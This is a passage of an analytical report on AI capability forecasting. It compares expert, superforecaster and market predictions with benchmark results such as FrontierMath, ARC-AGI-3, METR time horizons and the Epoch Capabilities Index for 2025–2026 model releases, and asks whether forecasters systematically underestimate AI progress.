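The small set also leaves a lot of room for luck. A model with an independent 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of the 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would do so rises to 39%. The models' results would actually be correlated, which lowers that figure. Still, LEAP asked for the highest score that any system would reach, and the institute notes that a later, lower score on new problems cannot reduce the answer. Forecasters should therefore have predicted a higher score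 than they expected from a typical leading model. The experts' forecast was certainly too low for the question as written, but it is less clear that they underestimated the models' ability, since five correct answers out of 15 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 58%.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, nine days before the wave closed. Panellists who answered late could have read about the model but could not have seen this score. The 33% is a good test of what experts predicted for the following year, but a poorer measure of release-day surprise because some of the forecasts came before the release and others after it.

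### A record that moved during Wave 8

METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Participants forecast what the record would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

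Time horizons tend to grow by doubling, so a logarithmic scale suits them. The experts expected 1.18 doublings in the 255 days to the end of the year, or one about every seven months. Mythos achieved 1.05 doublings within 18 days of the wave's opening. Its score was only 18 minutes below the experts' year-end forecast, with almost eight months left.

An expert's revised forecast should then have depended on how they interpreted Mythos. If Mythos had arrived early on an unchanged trend, 3.4 hours was still reasonable, though any further release would probably exceed it. If Mythos was the new starting point and the seven-month doubling time still held, the December forecast should have been about 6.6 hours.

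The long-range answers are harder to reconcile with the 2026 forecast. The median expert gave a 50% chance that some model would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.23 doublings. If that takes three to four years, each doubling takes 29 to 39 months, compared with seven in the 2026 forecast. The superforecasters' answers imply 10 to 20 months. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But anyone who gave both median expert answers was predicting that growth would become four or five times slower right after 2026.

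The institute published one median for the whole wave, so readers cannot tell how many people answered after METR's update. The gap between 1.5 and 3.1 hours also does not measure how surprising the launch was, because a leak had described Mythos in March and Anthropic had announced it in April.

### What percentage of a panel is 23%?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of AI progress. Their answer, 23%, became LEAP's most quoted early finding, but it was quoted as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, including in the institute's launch announcement. The announcement described the "rapid" scenario as a world where AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer, and the institute had not asked for the probability of that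 world.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer titotal showed why the difference matters, crediting another user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the error. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The average of the two shares is

$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% = 36\%$$

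titotal reports that the institute penalises squared errors, in which case an expert with a 23% belief should answer 36%. If it penalised absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

The calculation also works in reverse. An expert who answered 23% and expected the same voting behaviour would have believed rapid progress was only about 4% likely, while one who gave the same answer but expected shares of 80% and 5% would have believed it was 24% likely. Nobody can convert the published 23% into a probability without knowing how much each expert trusted the panel.

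Many respondents probably didn't do this calculation. The question came with more than three pages describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The institute had already dropped a question about AI in schools because people interpreted it in opposite ways.

After the criticism, the institute changed the wording in its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the question, arguing that it can count votes in 2030, while nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". Ezra Karger added that an expert who will always say "rapid" can still give useful information by predicting the other panellists' answers. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's results, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence.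 titotal accepted that the error did not invalidate the report, but noted that very few of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general. The proposed fix was to ask for the probability directly, then ask a second question about the panel's vote that could be scored.

Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario seems ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while Metaculus forecasters expect a reliable household robot in 2032. If the scenario is too ambitious, respondents who expect less have no option to choose, and the list may lead others to treat large advances as the minimum.

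A similar dispute arose over Wave 5, which included a question about when AI would outperform superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, which manages a pool of superforecasters and has an interest in the answer, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the published summary left out important nuance from the full report. In any case, an analyst looking for a prior should read the question text and the full results before using a headline number.

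### What a panel needs to measure a release

Neither project was designed to measure how surprising a particular launch is, but LEAP could do so with modest changes. The most important change concerns timing, because LEAP's waves last three or four weeks. If major models come out six times a year at random, a 30-day wave has a 39% chance of containing at least one launch, while a three-day wave has a 5% chance. Shorter waves would lose busy participants, but the institute could publish the date of each answer so that analysts can separate forecasts made before a release from those made after it.

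Panels also need to ask the same people the same question again. LEAP repeats some of its questions about once a year. In Wave 8 it asked for the second time how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 respondents who had also answered in the first wave, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Newcomers can't explain this rise, as they might for Metaculus's forecasts around GPT-4. But the two answers were nine months apart, with many releases in between, so the rise can't be attributed to a particular release.

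Repeating the question to the same people also makes small changes detectable. If *n* people answer twice, their answers have a standard deviation σ, and the correlation between the two rounds is ρ, the standard error of the average change is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

If the same 300 people answer a question in two rounds, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each round and a correlation of 0.8 between rounds, the standard error of the average change is 0.37 points. With two separate groups of 300, it would be 0.82 points. Asking the same panel three or four core questions every month would therefore be enough to detect a one-point change after a launch.

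Three percentiles are too few to measure a large surprise. Suppose an expert's median for a benchmark is 14% and their 75th percentile is 20%, and the model scores 33%. If the upper half of their distribution is normal, they gave a score at least that high a 1.6% chance, or 5.9 bits. If it is lognormal, with a longer tail, they gave it 5.3%, or 4.2 bits. Both curves fit the expert's answers equally well. Murphy and colleagues warn that their own fitted curves are less reliable in the tails, which matter most after an unexpected release. Asking for a 95th percentile would help, and LEAP has started to collect more extreme forecasts on some questions. In Wave 10, for example, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that rapid AI progress would lead to annual growth of at least 10% in advanced economies in 2050.

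A panel needs rules that still work when a benchmark changes, and some benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench Pro, replace their problems by design. LEAP's rules for FrontierMath exclude the hardest tier of problems. If the benchmark's owner changes the other problems, the institute will pay for a test on the version from April 2025. It can also adjust or reject a score if there is evidence that the problems leaked into training data. AI Digest had no comparable rule when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework.

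Recent waves of LEAP have moved away from benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises Wave 9, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered health, wealth and happiness under different rates of AI progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 85 if it is slow.

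Conditional forecasts like these can show how much a release should change forecasts of its consequences. If a new model made someone 10 percentage points more confident in rapid progress and 10 points less confident in slow progress, they should raise their forecast of life expectancy by about one year. If they raise it by five years, they have either learned something else or overreacted.

When LEAP launched, the institute planned to score the questions that resolved by the end of 2025 and identify the panel's most accurate members. The highlights of Wave 10 contain no such scores, so the published comparisons on LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon are the main evidence of how well the panel predicts AI capabilities. The institute had reason to highlight both because the results were striking. Questions on which AI progressed about as expected are less likely to be highlighted.

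## GPT-6 Astra in September 2026: one release, several yardsticks

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, Astra scored within about two points of the existing trend. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it solved all but one, while a rough forecast from December 2025 data would have put its score between 50% and 70%. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected the model to the games. Careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether the release was surprising, depending on which results they used.

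### An ordinary step on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it estimates every other model relative to them. It gives Astra 167 on its page about the model and 166 in an analysis of 16 September, which its *AI in math* summarises.

Epoch AI has also published two growth rates. In December 2025 Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the rise at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. A later table by Epoch AI gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Astra came out 392 days after GPT-5, so the lower rate predicts

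$$150 + 14 \times \frac{392}{365} = 165.0$$

and the higher rate predicts 166.6.

This calculation depends heavily on a single model, GPT-5. A straight line fitted to all 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 gives 165.3 for Astra's launch date, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.9 to 167.7. A score of 166 is at about the 70th percentile of that forecast, and 167 is at about the 88th. As with the trend lines for o3, a realistic interval would be wider, which would make Astra's score even less surprising.

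In mid-January the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of 2026, up from 154. AI Digest's survey for 2026 asked the same question. It closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A small play-money market, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, copied the survey's question and rules. On 25 March its traders gave a 17% chance to a year-end record below 165, 21% to one between 165 and 170, 29% to one between 170 and 175, and 33% to anything higher. The median was about 172.

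Neither forecast can be scored until the year ends, but a straight line from the record on the day of each forecast to its predicted year-end record gives a rough estimate of the implied record on 3 September.

| Basis of the forecast | Implied score on 3 September | Gap if Astra is 166 | Gap if Astra is 167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 plus 14 points a year | 165.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5 plus 15.5 points a year | 166.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
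| Line through 13 record-setting models | 165.3 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | 163.9 | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| Manifold, March 2026 | 166.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

These gaps are about as large as Epoch AI's revisions to its published scores. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reported the model's first score, from spring 2026. By September, Epoch AI listed the model at 161.7. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, moved from 161.1 to 162 within about two weeks. Scores change because Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can alter the estimates for the others. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the last model to set a record before September, runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

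The Manifold market uses the scores Epoch AI reports at the end of the year, so traders are partly forecasting these revisions. They put about a 4% probability on each point around 165 to 170. In that range, a revision of 2.7 points, like GPT-5.5 Pro's, would move a result by about 11 percentiles even if no company released anything.

Epoch AI also calculates the index separately for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A model whose overall score is on trend can therefore be ahead in one subject and behind in another.

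### FrontierMath Tier 4 and its corrected problems

Each Tier 4 problem came from a research project that took a professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks. The record score rose from about 5% to nearly 98% in fourteen months, but Epoch AI changed the problems during that time.

| Date | Record on Tier 4 | Version of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| October 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | Original |
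| December 2025 | 18.8% | Original |
| April 2026 | 40% (GPT-5.5 Pro) | Original |
| May 2026 | 48% | Original |
| June 2026 | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5) | Corrected |
| September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Corrected |

According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, which fixed 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If none of these 19 problems had ever given credit for a right answer, a perfect model would have scored only about 60% on the original version, and the 48% record from May would be as much as 79% of the sound problems. Some of the faults were probably milder than that, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, an unknown part of the rise between May and June came from the corrections.

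A comparison with the index supports this. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are less than one ECI point apart, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 40% on the original problems and Fable 5 scored 87.8% on the corrected ones. Epoch AI found in May that Claude models tend to do worse at mathematics than their overall scores suggest, so Fable 5's ability is less likely to explain the whole difference.

Forecasters had little warning of the errors. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of all FrontierMath problems and used 10% as a conservative estimate of the error rate. The June update changed or removed 147 of 350 problems (42%). Anyone who relied on the October estimate would have misjudged the highest score a model could reach.

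The January forecast on Planned Obsolescence gave no figure for Tier 4, predicting only that the score would be whatever Epoch AI's index implied. That score can be roughly estimated with a logistic curve, the shape the index assumes for every benchmark. GPT-5 Pro had an index score of 150.3 and scored 12.5% on Tier 4. In December the best Tier 4 score was 18.8%, and the best index score was Gemini 3 Pro's 154. If those two December records are treated as a pair, the curve gives 53% for a model at 166. However, Epoch AI's September table puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1, and that 0.9-point revision raises the estimate to 69%.

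Both forecasts are far below 97.6%. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, had expected to overestimate somewhat how hard the newest benchmarks were, because few models had scored well on them yet. When an index forecast is converted into a score on a new benchmark, that score is therefore likely to be too low.

The expert panel LEAP also forecasts FrontierMath, but its question leaves out Tier 4, so Astra's 97.6% doesn't show that the panel's forecast was wrong. LEAP's rule of falling back on the April 2025 problems could also distort the question's result. The June update corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the easier tiers and removed 5. If all 128 flawed problems had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would score 57% on the old version. A forecaster who expected excellent models could then lose to one who expected mediocre models, only because of the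 answer key.

High Tier 4 scores were no longer unusual when Astra appeared. On 16 June, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 98.9% chance that the Tier 4 record would reach 80% during the year. OpenAI's launch table, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, lists 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41, so Astra beat the previous record by four problems.

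Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for Astra's score. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the company could see 28 of the 48 problems then used for testing. Epoch AI kept the other 20 secret. Even if all seven removed problems came from the secret group, 13 secret problems remained, and Astra failed at most one of them.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

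ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize, whose earlier puzzles featured in the launch of o3. A model plays unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, because extra actions lower the score.

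The harness, the software that runs the games, determines what a model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface. The model can keep notes, but it loses the private reasoning it wrote before each move. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, lets a model use its developer's memory features. Astra can then keep its private reasoning and summarise a long game, as it does in OpenAI's own products. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort.

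| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

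Astra's lowest score with the Provider Adapter is 34 points above its highest with the Standard harness, so the choice of software affected its score more than how much the model reasoned.

Claude Opus 5 had set the previous record, 30.16%, in July on the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, a rise of 92 points. On the Standard harness alone, the rise from Sol to Astra is 55 points, so about two fifths of the reported jump came from the change of harness.

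Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize's staff expected that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize described this expectation only after the result, but the account is fairly credible because hindsight bias makes people less likely to admit they were wrong.

### Which score settles the forecast

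A forecast should be scored against a result from the same test conditions as the scores the forecaster had seen. Someone who predicted the ARC-AGI-3 record in August had seen scores of 7.8% and 30.16%, both from the Standard harness, so the matching result is the Standard harness score of 62.7%. It is also reasonable to ask for the best score by any method, and the answer to that question is 99.9%.

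ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and it believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argued the opposite in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026). It pointed out that the Standard harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, do neither. OpenAI had an interest in higher scores, but its argument is sound for judging what the product can do, though weaker for measuring a trend, which requires giving every model the same test.

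If the organisers choose between the harnesses after seeing the scores, they can make almost any forecast look good or bad. Suppose a forecast has a median of 45%, a 95th percentile of 75%, and a normal distribution on the logit scale. For the same model and forecast, a score of 62.7% is at about the 82nd percentile, a mild surprise, while a score of 99.9% is nine standard deviations above the median.

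Cost limits can change the answer too. The $10,000 limit that kept o3's most expensive run off ARC Prize's public leaderboard in 2024 would have excluded all twelve of Astra's runs. A $20,000 limit would have excluded every run on the Standard harness but allowed the 99.9% score.

AI Digest's rules, as the Manifold market copies them, allow helpful software if it gives the AI no unfair advantage over people, and they require that the AI cost no more than paying people to do equally well. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. At those rates, the 99.9% run cost as much as paying people for about 1,060 completed games. The public set has only 25 games, so the run cost about 40 times what the rules allow. Under a strict reading of these rules, probably neither of Astra's headline scores would count.

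A workable forecasting question would therefore specify the set of games, the harness, the spending limit and who must run the test. It would also need a rule for changes to these conditions, because ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and a question written in March could not have covered the second. The simplest rule is to keep the conditions that applied when the question opened and ask a separate question about the best score under any conditions.

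### What was left for launch day

OpenAI released the news about Astra in stages. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" and said the company could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the top level of OpenAI's risk scale. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) repeated the warning on 18 August.

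On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. It also reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and had found two previously unknown flaws in a follow-up test. OpenAI promised a release "soon" but would not give Axios a date (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Because OpenAI had announced the main cybersecurity findings two days earlier, they were hardly a surprise at the launch on 3 September.

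The August disclosures were about hacking and coding, so forecasts for mathematics and puzzle games had to rely on other evidence. By 13 August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) estimated that AI was well ahead of its January forecasts in mathematics and reaching milestones in general about 30% to 50% faster than expected. On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark made entirely of unsolved problems. Someone who had followed these developments would not have been very surprised by four more correct answers on Tier 4.

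Whether Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was a surprise depends on the curve used to forecast it. Three earlier scores were 0.4% for GPT-5.5, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. A straight line through them, plotted by release date, predicts 32% for 3 September, and a logistic curve predicts 66%. Astra's Standard score of 62.7% is 31 points above the first forecast and 3 points below the second. Three scores are too few to show which curve was right, so the close match with the logistic curve is weak evidence for it.

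Forecasters could also have estimated the effect of the second harness. OpenAI's July experiment had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 1.4 on the logit scale. Adding that gain to the two forecasts gives 66% and 89%, which are 34 and 11 points below the actual 99.9%. The estimate is crude because OpenAI measured the gain on another model and other games.

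| Measure | Known or predictable on 2 September | Result | Left for launch day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical rating, 100% on ExploitBench | Same | Almost nothing |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Record of 87.8% | 97.6% | Four problems |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard | 32% to 66% | 62.7% | −3 to +31 points |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 66% to 89% | 99.9% | +11 to +34 points |
| ECI | About 165 | 166 or 167 | One or two points |

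Epoch AI's comparison with Fable 5.1, which came 13 days after launch, showed Astra three points behind in software engineering. Anyone who had taken the August statement about coding to mean that Astra would lead the field should then have lowered their opinion of the model.

Astra's cost and speed were a different kind of surprise. On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found that Astra only tied with Fable 5.1 on its general index, but cost about 40% as much per task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task in simulations, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecast of scores alone would have missed most of this improvement, because Astra reached similar scores with much less time or money.

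## Do AI forecasts err in one direction? The pooled record

LEAP's panellists underestimated AI on LiveCodeBench Pro and on METR's time horizon, much as forecasters had in the 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament. If forecasters usually underestimate AI, they can raise their next forecasts, and the next release should surprise them less. If their errors cancel out over many questions, raising the forecasts would make them less accurate.

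### How much to correct for past errors

AI Digest's survey for 2025 shows how small a justified correction can be. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the outcomes were above the median forecasts by an average *ē* of 0.27 on the logit scale. The standard error *s* of that average is 0.34, so the forecasters' true average error could easily be zero. A forecaster should therefore apply only part of it:

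$$\text{correction} = \bar{e} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

τ is the size of bias that the forecaster thought plausible before seeing the record. If τ is 0.3, the forecaster should apply 44% of the average error, which raises a forecast of 50% to 53%. Applying all of it would give 57%, but a larger correction needs a longer record. If the four errors are positively correlated, the standard error is larger and the correction should be smaller still.

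### The 2019 Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, with prize money, on questions with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, he found the percentile at which the result fell in the site's combined forecast at the time the question closed. He reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

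Across all 69 questions, the percentiles were spread evenly enough that a standard statistical test detected no bias. With so few questions, the test detects bias only if the share of results below some percentile differs from the expected share by about 16 points or more. It could have missed a bias that put 35% of results below the forecast median instead of 50%.

The picture changed when Prieto separated the questions by subject.

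| Subject | Example | Forecasts compared with results |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of text or images | Too low |
| Computing power | Total power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Too high |
| Publications | Number of papers in a research field by a given date | Too high |
| Economics | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, but within chance |

The forecasts looked unbiased overall because errors in opposite directions cancelled, and how far they cancelled depended on which questions the organisers chose. Suppose benchmark results fall at the 65th percentile of the forecasts on average and all other results at the 45th. A set with one benchmark question in four would average 50 and look unbiased, while a set of only benchmark questions would average 65 and look strongly biased.

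Prieto doubts that some of the other subjects measure AI progress. The fastest supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions deserve the most weight in predicting a new model's scores.

The forecasts were not very accurate in either direction. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range, but their average score was well below the site's usual level. The ones that expected too much were often badly wrong. Results fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, while for a well-calibrated forecaster they would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

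Prieto also summarises earlier reviews of Metaculus forecasts. One from July 2021 covered 64 AI questions and found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. Metaculus's own review in 2023 covered 152 AI questions and found that the forecasts beat chance but were less accurate than those on other subjects. Prieto found no bias in a set of 34 questions from 2019 and 2020 that top Metaculus users and AI safety specialists answered.

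None of these reviews includes much evidence about recent years. Most of the tournament questions Prieto analysed came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored a more recent set of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most and AI experts underestimated it less. He found that only the heads of AI companies were usually too optimistic, by a small margin. Todd suggests that when an executive predicts something within six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

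| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench Pro figure is uncertain. A score of 53% would mean solving eight of the 15 hard problems, but the Forecasting Research Institute credited GPT-5.2 with five, or 33%. Both scores are above Todd's forecast.

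Of his formal forecasts as a member of LEAP, three have outcomes within his intervals and two were much too low. He gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, although a rise from 2% to 4% is roughly as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

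Only the second was a mistake in reasoning. Someone who thinks two trends are equally likely and forecasts the midpoint will be wrong whichever one occurs. If progress had slowed, the same forecasts would have been too high by a similar amount. Forecasters can correct the error by using the faster trend, as Todd did by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, so the result has a surprisal of at least 3.8 bits if the proof is sound.

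His scoring date makes underestimates easier to find. He published in October 2026, but many of the forecasts are for the end of the year. A low forecast is proven wrong as soon as a model passes it, while a high one can't be proven wrong until the year ends. Suppose that five of ten forecasts will prove too low and five too high. By October, models may already have passed three of the low ones, so an interim count would find three underestimates and no overestimates. His own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue may turn out to be too high, but it was still unresolved when he wrote.

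### How AI 2027's authors graded their scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and moving quickly towards superintelligence. Its authors later compared actual changes in various quantities with those in the scenario, and estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 12 months of the story take about 18 months. By August 2026 they put the pace at 70% to 90%, or 13 to 17 months for the same 12 months of the story.

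The results behind the average varied widely. In the first grading, AI companies' revenue was at about 80% of the predicted level, but the speed-up that AI gave to their own software research was at only 17%, partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of that speed-up at the scenario's starting date. Revenue later overtook the scenario, which had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

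The second grading also left out some older predictions, so the rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't measure how much progress sped up. A pace below 100% also doesn't show that the authors expected too much, because their median dates for the main milestones were later than the scenario's. Progress could be slower than in the scenario and still faster than they forecast.

### Benchmark forecasts and real work

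In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the popular forecasts had greatly overestimated what AI can do outside benchmarks. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published on how often AI succeeds at their own staff's tasks. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, they had the same success rate on 16-minute tasks, after he allowed for unclear requests and faulty tools.

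Forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks expect models to complete much longer tasks. One common rule is that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam calculates that such estimates were 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's, and that the original *AI 2027* scenario's estimate was more than 100 times too high.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. The horizon doubles every four months at 15 index points a year, so real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks if both improved at the same rate. Naam says the rates differ, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If so, the delay is getting longer.

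Other estimates of the gap are far smaller. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a third to a half of the horizon on METR's tests, and finds no sign that the gap is growing quickly. It also reports that the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks is around 20 times longer than on METR's tests, while its writer had expected it to be about four times longer.

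The choice of success rate may explain part of the disagreement between Redwood Research and Naam. Suppose that a model completes half of all one-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks, and that its odds of failure are proportional to task length. If 15% of real requests fail whatever their length, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool breaks, the 50% horizon drops from 60 minutes to 42, but the 80% horizon drops from 15 minutes to less than four. Small changes in how analysts treat such failures can therefore change the 80% horizon severalfold. Naam acknowledges this uncertainty but says it hardly affects his conclusions.

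His evidence does not contradict Todd's. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, and some people then inferred too much about real work from high scores. Prieto had seen a similar pattern by 2023, when benchmarks were improving quickly and the other indicators lagged. Revenue doesn't fit the pattern. It depends on real customers, yet forecasters have underestimated it too.

### Which forecasts get counted

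A collection of forecasts can be biased even if the forecasters are not. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor gathered public predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI. One writer on X expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, by the end of the year, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. In March 2025, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor judged false in any useful sense.

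As Taylor notes, the likely cause is that people who make striking predictions about the near future usually expect AI to be impressive. Inviting a panel and asking everyone the same questions reduces this effect, and panels surveyed this way mostly erred in the opposite direction.

Scoring forecasts against strict deadlines also hides how far off they were. Taylor's list includes someone who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That forecast failed, but if OpenAI's proof is correct, AI solved one within nine months of the deadline, and the researchers who expected 2054 were wrong by far more.

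| Set of forecasts | Questions with answers | Forecasts compared with results |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus questions reviewed in 2021 | 64 | Weak sign of being too high |
| 2019 Metaculus tournament | 69 | No overall bias, benchmarks too low |
| 2021 contest, first year | 4 | 3 too low, 1 too high |
| 2022 tournament, four AI results | 4 | 4 too low |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 7 | 5 too low, 2 too high |
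| Public predictions collected by Taylor | Not counted | Mostly too high |

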